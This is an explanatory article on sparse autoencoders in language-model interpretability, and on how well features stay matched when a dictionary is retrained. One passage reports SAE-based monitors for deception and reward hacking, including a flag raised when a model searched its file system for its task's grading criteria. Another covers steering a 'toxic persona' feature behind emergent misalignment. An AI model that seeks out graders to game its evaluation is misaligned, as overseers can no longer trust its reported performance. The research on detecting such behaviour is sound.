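# Keeping a stable vocabulary of model features when sparse autoencoders are retrained

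## What is a feature dictionary, and what is lost when it is retrained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called features (or "latents" in some papers), and the full set from one training run is called a dictionary. Since 2023, researchers have written descriptions for millions of features, drawn diagrams of model behaviour with features as the nodes, and used features to change or monitor what a model does. Each piece of this work refers to the features of a particular dictionary. A second training run produces a different dictionary, in which some features closely resemble the old ones and many do not, so there is no obvious way to restate a finding about the old features in terms of the new ones.

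### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, a few hundred in a small model and thousands in a large one. These numbers are called activations, and the list is called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Researchers initially hoped to interpret a model one neuron at a time by collecting the texts on which a neuron is most active and looking for what they have in common.

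That method failed for many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some must interfere with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that superposition is useful only if each feature is rarely active.

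If the hypothesis holds, directions are better units than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a direction, or feature, for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The neuron whose activity tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search of the neurons alone would have missed it.

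### How an SAE computes its features

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard ReLU version in two steps. Written one feature at a time, for an activation vector $x$ and a dictionary of $n$ features, they are

$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder, whose weights form a table with one row, $e_i$, per feature. To compute the activation $z_i$ of feature $i$, the encoder subtracts a shared constant $b$ from the input $x$, multiplies the result by $e_i$, adds the feature's own constant $c_i$, and sets any negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. The feature "fires" when $z_i$ is above zero. The second line is the decoder, whose weights form a table with one column per feature, the decoder direction $d_i$. The decoder multiplies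 each $z_i$ by $d_i$, sums the results, and adds $b$ back to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Each feature therefore has an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the output.

Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared error of the copy and the second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. The formula contains no reference to meaning. That so many features turn out to be readable is an empirical finding, and the training does not guarantee it.

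Take a toy model with four activations and a dictionary of eight features, and set the constants to zero. Suppose that on some token features 2, 5 and 7 fire with strengths 5, 2 and 10:

$$(3, 10, 2, 8) = 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 0, 1, 0) + 10\,(0, 0.6, 0, 0.8)$$

A person who had looked at many texts might label the three features "legal text", "plural noun" and "start of a quotation". The copy is exact, but the penalty still adds $17\lambda$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss would be lower if feature 5 fired at 1.5 instead of 2, because the error would grow by 0.25 while the penalty would fall by 0.5. Gao and colleagues count this shrinking of every activation among the faults of the ReLU design.

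Their alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the copying error alone. In the toy example, $k = 3$ reproduces the vector exactly, while $k = 2$ drops feature 5 and gives the copy (3, 10, 0, 8). In a ReLU SAE, a feature's activation can be computed from its own encoder row and the constants. In a TopK SAE, it also depends on the other features, because only the $k$ largest activations are kept. Saving a single TopK feature without the others therefore doesn't preserve the rule for when it fires.

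Many other designs now exist, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several. Gated SAEs decide whether a feature fires separately from how strongly, JumpReLU SAEs learn a firing threshold, and BatchTopK SAEs limit the total number of active features across a batch of inputs. None of them copies the activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's copies, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

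### Why a feature's number carries no meaning

The decoder adds its features together, so their order doesn't affect the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) imagine shuffling the rows of the encoder and shuffling the columns of the decoder to match. The weights would look quite different, but the SAE would contain the same features and give the same output for every input. In the toy dictionary, if features 5 and 8 swapped slots, the vector (3, 10, 2, 8) would still be the same three-part sum.

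A feature's number in the dictionary depends on the random weights at the start of training. Feature 4,812 in one run is therefore unrelated to feature 4,812 in the next, unless the second run started from the first run's weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Adverbs of frequency such as "often" were feature 1,817 in one SAE and feature 66 in the other, and percent signs were feature 14,931 in one and feature 5,456 in the other.

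Bricken and colleagues named each feature by its model, run and number. Their Arabic script feature is A/1/3450, and its closest counterpart in a second model is B/1/1334. These names identify each feature unambiguously, but they don't show which features correspond across runs. To find the counterpart, they had to compare activations over about 41 million tokens.

### Labels and their scores

Since the numbers mean nothing, people refer to features by their labels, and for dictionaries of this size a language model has to write the labels. The method predates SAEs. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that GPT-4 had labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Most of the labels scored poorly, and only just over 1,000 reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 is best.

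In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to SAEs. They show a language model 40 short passages on which a feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a brief description. A second model uses only that description to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages. In simulation scoring, it predicts the activation at every token. In detection scoring, it identifies which passages make the feature fire, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens have been marked. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the same descriptions, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

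That agreement is respectable, but the scores are still too unstable to follow one feature over time. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used test suite, scores each label on 14 passages, so one changed judgement moves the accuracy by seven percentage points. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the instability on two models. On the smaller one, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the SAE design for less than 7%. Average scores barely changed between draws. But the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, for every scoring method except fuzzing, which was unreliable in other ways. A label may therefore score worse after retraining only because it was tested on different passages.

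Labels also cannot serve as identifiers, because different features often share one. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features with hand-written labels that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had released in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The features had 235 distinct labels between them; 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label leaves uncertainty equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely candidates. These figures are inflated because the set covers two models and many layers, and stating the model and layer would separate many of the duplicates. Some would remain, such as the ten features labelled "she" at a single location in a single model.

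### What people build on a dictionary

Public catalogues collect feature labels. Neuronpedia, the largest, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions. One entry, at the address Llama3.1-8B, 17-LLAMASCOPE-RES-131K, 82294, has the automatic label "references to API endpoints and related programming elements"; users can add comments or put the feature on a list. After retraining, the label, comments and list entries stay at the old address, and the new dictionary starts with no labels. Users can also lose access to the old dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire offered its SAE features for Llama 3.3 70B through a public interface, as its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes, but deprecated that interface in February 2026.

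Retraining can do more damage to circuit diagrams, because they record relations between features. Marks and colleagues traced how a small model, Pythia-70M, makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, and drew the result as a circuit of 86 nodes. Nearly every claim in such a diagram is that one feature promotes another. If half the nodes have no counterpart in a new dictionary, the other half cannot be treated as the same circuit, because the missing effects now run through features that nobody has traced.

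Edits come off better. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, and then switched off the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the accuracy with which the classifier's output predicted gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to a coin toss. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula for a clean edit. For a single feature it reduces to

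$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction and $z_i'$ the new activation. The rest of the dictionary appears only in so far as it helps set $z_i$. An engineer who has stored the old SAE can go on making the edit to the same model indefinitely. But the person's judgement about which features were irrelevant applies to the old list, and somebody has to make it again for a new one.

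The same holds for steering, in which researchers add a fixed multiple of $d_i$ to push the model's behaviour one way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched a dictionary of 2.1 million features to find out why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field made it malicious in others. Their best candidate was "latent #10", the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The 10 is the feature's rank by average increase in activation across nine fine-tuned models, so "#10" would be a different feature with another dictionary or another nine models.

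Detectors depend on a threshold as well as a feature. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports training an SAE on one snapshot of a model and picking out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the score of a task). Its staff then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. One flag came from a "strategic manipulation" feature that fired while the model was searching a file system for its task's grading criteria. With a new dictionary, the staff would have to find a feature for each concept and set its threshold again. A rise in flags after the switch could then come from a change in the model or from the new detectors.

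### Five kinds of change

"Retraining" covers several different events, and the evidence on each is separate.

- A new random seed changes only the starting weights of the SAE.
- A new size changes the number of features, and a larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting.
- New data means that researchers collect the activations from other texts, for instance from computer code instead of web pages.
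- A new SAE design changes the sparsity rule, as in a move from ReLU to TopK, or its setting, such as $k$ or $\lambda$.
- An update to the model itself changes the activations that the SAE has to describe.

As long as the model stays the same, the old dictionary describes it as well as before, and anyone who kept the dictionary's weights can still run it. But retraining makes old findings harder to compare with new ones. If the model changes too, the old features may no longer fit its activations, and a stored direction or threshold can then fail without warning. A laboratory that updates its model may also train a bigger SAE on newer text at the same time, and then nobody can tell which change removed a given feature.

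For more than two decades, biologists have used a changing vocabulary called the Gene Ontology (GO), a shared list of terms for what genes and their products do and where in the cell they do it. Each term has a name, a written definition and a permanent identifier; "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739. Databases cite these identifiers in annotations, which record that a particular gene product has a particular function or location. Editors constantly revise the list as knowledge grows, merging some terms and withdrawing others, but older annotations and papers still cite the old identifiers. The editors therefore keep those identifiers on record and suggest replacements where they can.

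## How can one tell whether two dictionaries contain the same feature?

Unlike GO terms, features have no permanent identifiers, so a researcher checking whether an old feature still exists has to search the new dictionary for a similar one. The researcher could compare the features' decoder directions, their encoder rows, the tokens on which they fire, their labels, or how the model's output changes when each is removed. Most published work compares decoder directions because that requires only the stored weights, but two features with similar directions can still differ in the other respects.

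### Comparing directions

The usual measure is the decoder cosine. For feature $i$ of dictionary A and feature $j$ of dictionary B, it is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

which is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs each feature of A with the feature of B that has the highest cosine, and counts the pair as a match if the cosine reaches a threshold. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set the threshold at 0.7 and use the rule to give every feature a reappearance rate. They train one SAE as the anchor and $N$ others from different seeds, and compute

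$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of the other dictionaries in which } \max_j c_{ij} \ge 0.7}{N}$$

In their main experiment, $N$ is 95. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for a match. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and only about half of one direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other. Still, chance would almost never produce such a cosine. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell for every SAE design they tested, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same, so comparisons between designs are more reliable than any single percentage.

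Under the nearest-neighbour rule, several features of A can have the same partner in B. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the largest total cosine. A small example shows how the two rules can differ. Suppose each dictionary has three features, with these decoder cosines:

| | B1 "legal text" | B2 "surnames" | B3 "percent signs" |
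|---|---|---|---|
| A1 "court cases" | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2 "statutes" | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 "percent signs" | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, so all three features of A have a match above 0.7. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives cosines that add up to 0.97, while pairing A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 gives 1.55. The algorithm picks the larger total, so A1 is matched at a cosine of 0.64 and counts as lost, even though its cosine with B1 is the highest in the table.

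The nearest-neighbour rule also has a weakness, because its result depends on which dictionary one starts from. Starting from B, only two of the three features have a match, because the best partner for "surnames" reaches just 0.64. Both counts reflect real differences between the dictionaries. A has two narrow features where B has a single broad one, a split that one-to-one matching cannot represent, and B has a feature that A lacks.

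For dictionaries that differ only in their seed, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching hardly matters. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with one-to-one matching and found that 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matched features under both rules. These checks are weaker evidence for dictionaries of different sizes, where one-to-one matching has to leave some features unmatched. Nearest-neighbour matching also needs less computation. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds one-to-one matches, can match two dictionaries of 6,144 features in under two seconds on a current desktop chip, but its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so a dictionary twenty times larger could take thousands of times as long.

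The decoder cosine ignores the encoder row, so it gives little information about when a feature fires. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They call a feature "shared" only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In their first pair of dictionaries, the matched features fell into two groups, one with high cosines and one with low cosines, which partly justifies a threshold between them. Where the two runs disagreed about the partner, both cosines were usually low.

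*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to check whether the encoder matching and the decoder matching agree. If a clear margin separates the underlying features, both matchings give the correct pairing with probability approaching one. If they disagree on a real dictionary, either the training has not reached that point or the features are too close together to tell apart.

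Published percentages often come from different versions of these rules. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of features with a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.7 and the stricter "shared" count. It also treats a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder direction is above 0.1, which filters out features that collapsed during training. Dropping dead features from the total can raise the percentage even when the same features match.

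### One score for two dictionaries

Some researchers want a single number for a pair of dictionaries. The mean maximum cosine is the average of the nearest-neighbour cosines, and in the example above it is 0.89 starting from A and 0.80 starting from B. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a symmetric score built on one-to-one matching, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ features each,

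$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways to give each feature of A its own partner in B. In the example the best pairing has cosines of 0.64, 0.91 and 0.80, so the score is 0.78. Despite the name, the score involves no correlation between activations, only the angles between decoder directions.

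The formula uses the absolute value of the cosine, so −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. Song and colleagues take this from independent component analysis, where components can be positive or negative and flipping the sign of one changes nothing. In the SAEs described so far, activations are never negative, so features that point in opposite directions push the model in opposite ways and are not interchangeable. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign of the cosine.

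To test what PW-MCC measures, Song and colleagues trained several SAEs on artificial data generated from a known set of features. When the SAEs had as many features as the true set, the score between two runs was close to the score between a run and the true set. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, each run scored 0.95 against the true set, but the runs scored only 0.77 against one another. Several learned features could represent the same true feature equally well, and different runs learned different ones. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, the score against the true set fell to 0.75 and the score between runs to 0.60. A low PW-MCC between real dictionaries can therefore mean either that the features are poor or that there are more of them than the data require.

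Averages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic and has 128-dimensional activations. The mean maximum cosine between seeds eventually reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the roughly 0.30 that random dictionaries score in a space that small. Early in training, reconstruction error had levelled off while agreement between seeds was still no better than chance, so an SAE that reconstructs activations well may not yet have features worth matching. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* provides a baseline by reporting each stability score next to the score for random dictionaries.

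### Do matched features have the same meaning?

Song and colleagues tested this on two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They matched the features one to one and sorted the pairs by cosine similarity. For a sample of pairs, they had a language model label both features. A language model then rated how similar the two labels were, from 1 to 10.

| Decoder cosine | Pairs in the range | Average similarity of labels |
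|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Features with similar directions tend to have similar labels. But each average in the table comes from only 20 pairs, and the top range contains 83% of all the pairs, from barely acceptable matches to near-perfect ones. The table therefore cannot show whether a pair at 0.7 agrees in meaning as well as a pair at 0.95. Paulo and Belrose give an example of two percent-sign features whose labels are almost identical at an average cosine of only 0.75. In another of their pairs, at 0.44, one label describes abbreviations in legal citations and the other is "Punctuation marks". They picked these pairs for their label scores, so the examples illustrate the range but not how common each case is.

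McCann found that many different features share a label, so similar labels are weaker evidence of a match than they look. A good interpretability score doesn't guarantee a match either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which parts of the network keep their random starting weights, or stay close to them, throughout training. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose own weights were random. Labels for those features could still score well, but few of the features reappeared under another seed when checked with the cosine test.

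### Comparing the tokens on which features fire

Another approach is to run both SAEs over the same text and correlate the activations of their features, as Bricken and colleagues did to find the counterpart of their Arabic feature. This also works for SAEs trained on different language models, where the cosine between decoder directions means little because the models' activation spaces have no common axes. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses activation correlations to pair features across models.

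The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* warns against relying on the decoder alone to match features across models. It reports mean maximum decoder cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between SAEs for Pythia models trained from different seeds, but the encoder of one model's SAE failed badly on the other model's activations.

Correlation has practical limits. It takes a lot of text to collect enough examples of a rare feature, and two features count as similar only if they fire on the very same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, relax the second requirement. They collect the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and represent the feature by the model's activation vectors at those tokens, each weighted by how strongly the feature fires there. The distance between two features is the lowest cost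 of turning one weighted set into the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}$$

Here $C_{pq}$ is the distance between the vector at token $p$ of feature $i$ and the vector at token $q$ of feature $j$, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. The plan $\pi$ has to use up all the weight on both sides. This is an optimal transport problem.

Suppose one feature fires equally on "often" and "rarely", and another equally on "frequently" and "seldom". They share no tokens, so their activations don't correlate. Suppose also that the model's vectors for "often" and "frequently" are 1 unit apart, those for "rarely" and "seldom" are also 1 apart, and the other two combinations are 4 apart. The transport plan with the smallest average distance moves half the weight from "often" to "frequently" and half from "rarely" to "seldom", for an average distance of $0.5 \times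 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. For a percent-sign feature whose vectors lie 10 units from both "often" and "rarely", the average distance would be 10.

Cao and colleagues tested the transport method mainly on features from different layers of one model. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model comparing feature labels judged 58.6% of the transport matches to be similar, compared with 20.4% of the matches by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. They also swapped each feature for its match and measured how well the model still predicted text. On Gemma, the loss was 2.74784 with transport and 2.74774 with decoder cosines, so the model predicted text almost equally well with either method despite the large gap in label similarity.

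Matching across seeds is easier because both dictionaries describe the same activation space, so transport may have less of an advantage there. Some evidence comes from a single layer, where volunteers clearly preferred transport's matches in a blind comparison covering 100 features involved in adding two digits. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares cosine and transport matching across seeds and tests the matches by removing or substituting features.

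Cao and colleagues also prove a result that would be useful for any matching rule that picks the smallest distance. If every estimated distance is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the true best match is closer than the runner-up by more than $2\epsilon$, the method picks the true best match. When the gap is smaller, the match may be an accident of the sample, so it is worth storing the runner-up's distance with any mapping between two dictionaries.

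### Does removing the match have the same effect?

For model editing, a match is useful only if the new feature can be used in place of the old one. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests this directly on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into one vector per patch. Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and used one-to-one matching by decoder cosine similarity to find each feature's partner in the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

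For each pair, Li subtracted everything the original feature adds at its layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the encoder's output, $\delta$. Li then restored the layer, removed the match instead, and recorded that change as $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over 500 images that played no part in the SAEs' training. The error is 0 if the two removals do exactly the same thing and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the right effect at half the strength only just passes.

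| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share of all 2,560 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

The controls show that a pair is unlikely to pass by chance. When Li matched the features into SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. The same was true when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the partners. The bound of 0.25 is a choice, but it matters less than the setting. With a bound of 0.5, the share that passes at DINOv2 layer 6 rises only to 16%.

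In these three settings, every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. But at DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs above both thresholds (41%) failed. Thresholds like those in the "shared" rule are therefore much better at ruling pairs out than at confirming them.

Some matches may have failed because of feature splitting, where the other dictionary does the same job with several features. Li tested this by replacing the single match with up to eight features chosen to imitate the original, and then with a weighted sum over the entire second dictionary. In the setting where single matches passed 1,790 times, these replacements passed 1,795 and 1,852 times. Hardly any of the pairs with weak cosines passed with either replacement, so at least in these encoders, most of the missing features had not simply split.

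The reason that two high cosines can fall short becomes clear at the layer where the edit takes place. On a given token, the original feature adds $z\,d$ and its match adds $z'd'$, where both directions have length 1. Li defines the layer error as the squared difference between these contributions, summed over all tokens and divided by the summed squared size of the original's contribution. Multiplying out the square gives

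$$\frac{\sum \|z'd' - z\,d\|^2}{\sum \|z\,d\|^2} = \frac{\sum z^2 + \sum z'^2 - 2\,(d\cdot d')\sum z z'}{\sum z^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The 1 is the original feature's contribution, all of which counts as error if the match removes nothing. The $r^2$ is the size of what the match removes, where $r$ is the overall strength of the match's activations divided by that of the original's. The last term subtracts the overlap between the two, which depends on the decoder cosine $c$ and on $\rho$, the cosine between their activations across all tokens. $\rho$ is 1 if the features fire on the same tokens in the same proportions and 0 if they never fire together.

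| $c$ (direction) | $\rho$ (firing) | $r$ (strength) | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.67 | no |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | no |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.51 | no |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.36 | no |

If the two features are equally strong, $r = 1$ and the error is $2 - 2c\rho$, so it stays within 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. With a decoder cosine of $c = 0.7$, the error exceeds 0.25 even if the features fire in perfect unison ($\rho = 1$). It still does if their strengths differ, because the lowest possible error, reached at $r = c\rho$, is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, which is at least 0.51 for $c = 0.7$. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to predict the output test on a separate setting, the best decoder threshold was 0.96.

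The layer error predicts the output test well. Li's rule predicts that a pair passes if its layer error is at most 0.25. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while the rule based on the two fitted cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it still made fewer errors than the fitted-cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. The activation cosine $\rho$ alone also did well, with 41, 57 and 45 errors on the new images in the three settings, against 65, 56 and 81 for the two direction cosines together. That supports the older practice of matching by activations, at least when both SAEs describe the same layer.

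These results come from vision encoders and ReLU SAEs trained on 4,000 images, and pass rates for language models could be quite different. The algebra of the layer error holds for any SAE with unit-length decoder directions, because it depends only on what each feature adds. Two features that agree at the layer may still disagree at the output, depending on the rest of the network.

To test whether features that pass keep their meaning, Li also named each feature after the kind of object it fires on. More than nine in ten features fitted no single object category, so the test was inconclusive. Among the few pairs in which both features got a name, 30 had failed the output test, and the names agreed in 29 of those. Broad object names are crude labels, but in those 29 pairs, removing one feature had a different effect from removing the other even though they shared a name.

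The layer error is fast enough to compute for every pair. At DINOv2 layer 6, it took about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the computation that both tests need, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. Li suggests screening all pairs by layer error and keeping the output test for edits whose final effect matters. The second step is still necessary because a low layer error does not guarantee a low output error. One pair passed comfortably with a layer error of 0.178, but its output error was 0.451 on images that Li had not used before.

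## How many features survive a change of random seed?

A new seed is the mildest of the five kinds of change, since it alters only the SAE's starting weights. Even so, estimates of the share of features that have a match in a second run range from 30% to more than 90%. The estimates vary partly because the SAEs themselves differ and partly because researchers counted different things.

### Two runs, nine runs and ninety-six

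Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds and compared each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run. The early results were encouraging for SAEs trained in the usual way, to copy the activations, which learned similar features both times. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output did not, which suggested to the researchers that many different sets of features can produce the same output.

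Paulo and Belrose then found much less agreement between TopK SAEs. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text. Under their strict rule, which checks the encoder as well as the decoder, only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

Comparing two runs doesn't show whether an unmatched feature would turn up again in a third. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all nine. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight comparisons ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), so the same features must repeatedly fail to match. The unmatched share shrank more and more slowly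 as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some features may therefore stay unique to their run however many others are trained, though nine runs provide limited evidence for that extrapolation.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared many more runs, training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and $k = 64$, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen feature had about a three-in-four chance of a match in any other run. Some 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in nearly every other run, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. The remaining 38% must have an average rate of about 0.6 to produce the overall figure.

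These shares vary considerably by model and layer. In a separate sweep over models and layers with dictionaries of the same size, Gerasimov and colleagues found 34% stable and 22% unstable features at layer 4 of GPT-2, but 68% and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. Layer 7 of GPT-2 had 45% and 8% in that sweep, compared with 52% and 10% in the main experiment, so a gap of a few points between two papers means little.

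Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should routinely report consistency. They measured it with PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across seeds. Their best TopK SAEs scored 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose conclude from their own figures that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

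### Which features come back?

How often a feature fires is somewhat related to whether it reappears when the seed changes. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from their Pythia-160M TopK SAEs by firing frequency, using the lower of the two features' frequencies for each pair.

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Average decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
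| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The trend is clear, but the extremes contain very few features. The third and fourth rows hold five-sixths of the pairs, and the average cosine rises by only 0.05 between them, while cosines within the third row have a standard deviation of 0.21. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features fire more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship between frequency and stability. Their rarest features tended to have no match anywhere, but many unmatched features fired more often than features found in all nine runs.

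Labels separate stable from unstable features better. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the features and kept the labels that predicted firing reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor" or "wr", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labels sorted into two unnamed groups, GPT-5 assigned 88 of another 100 to the correct group from the wording alone.

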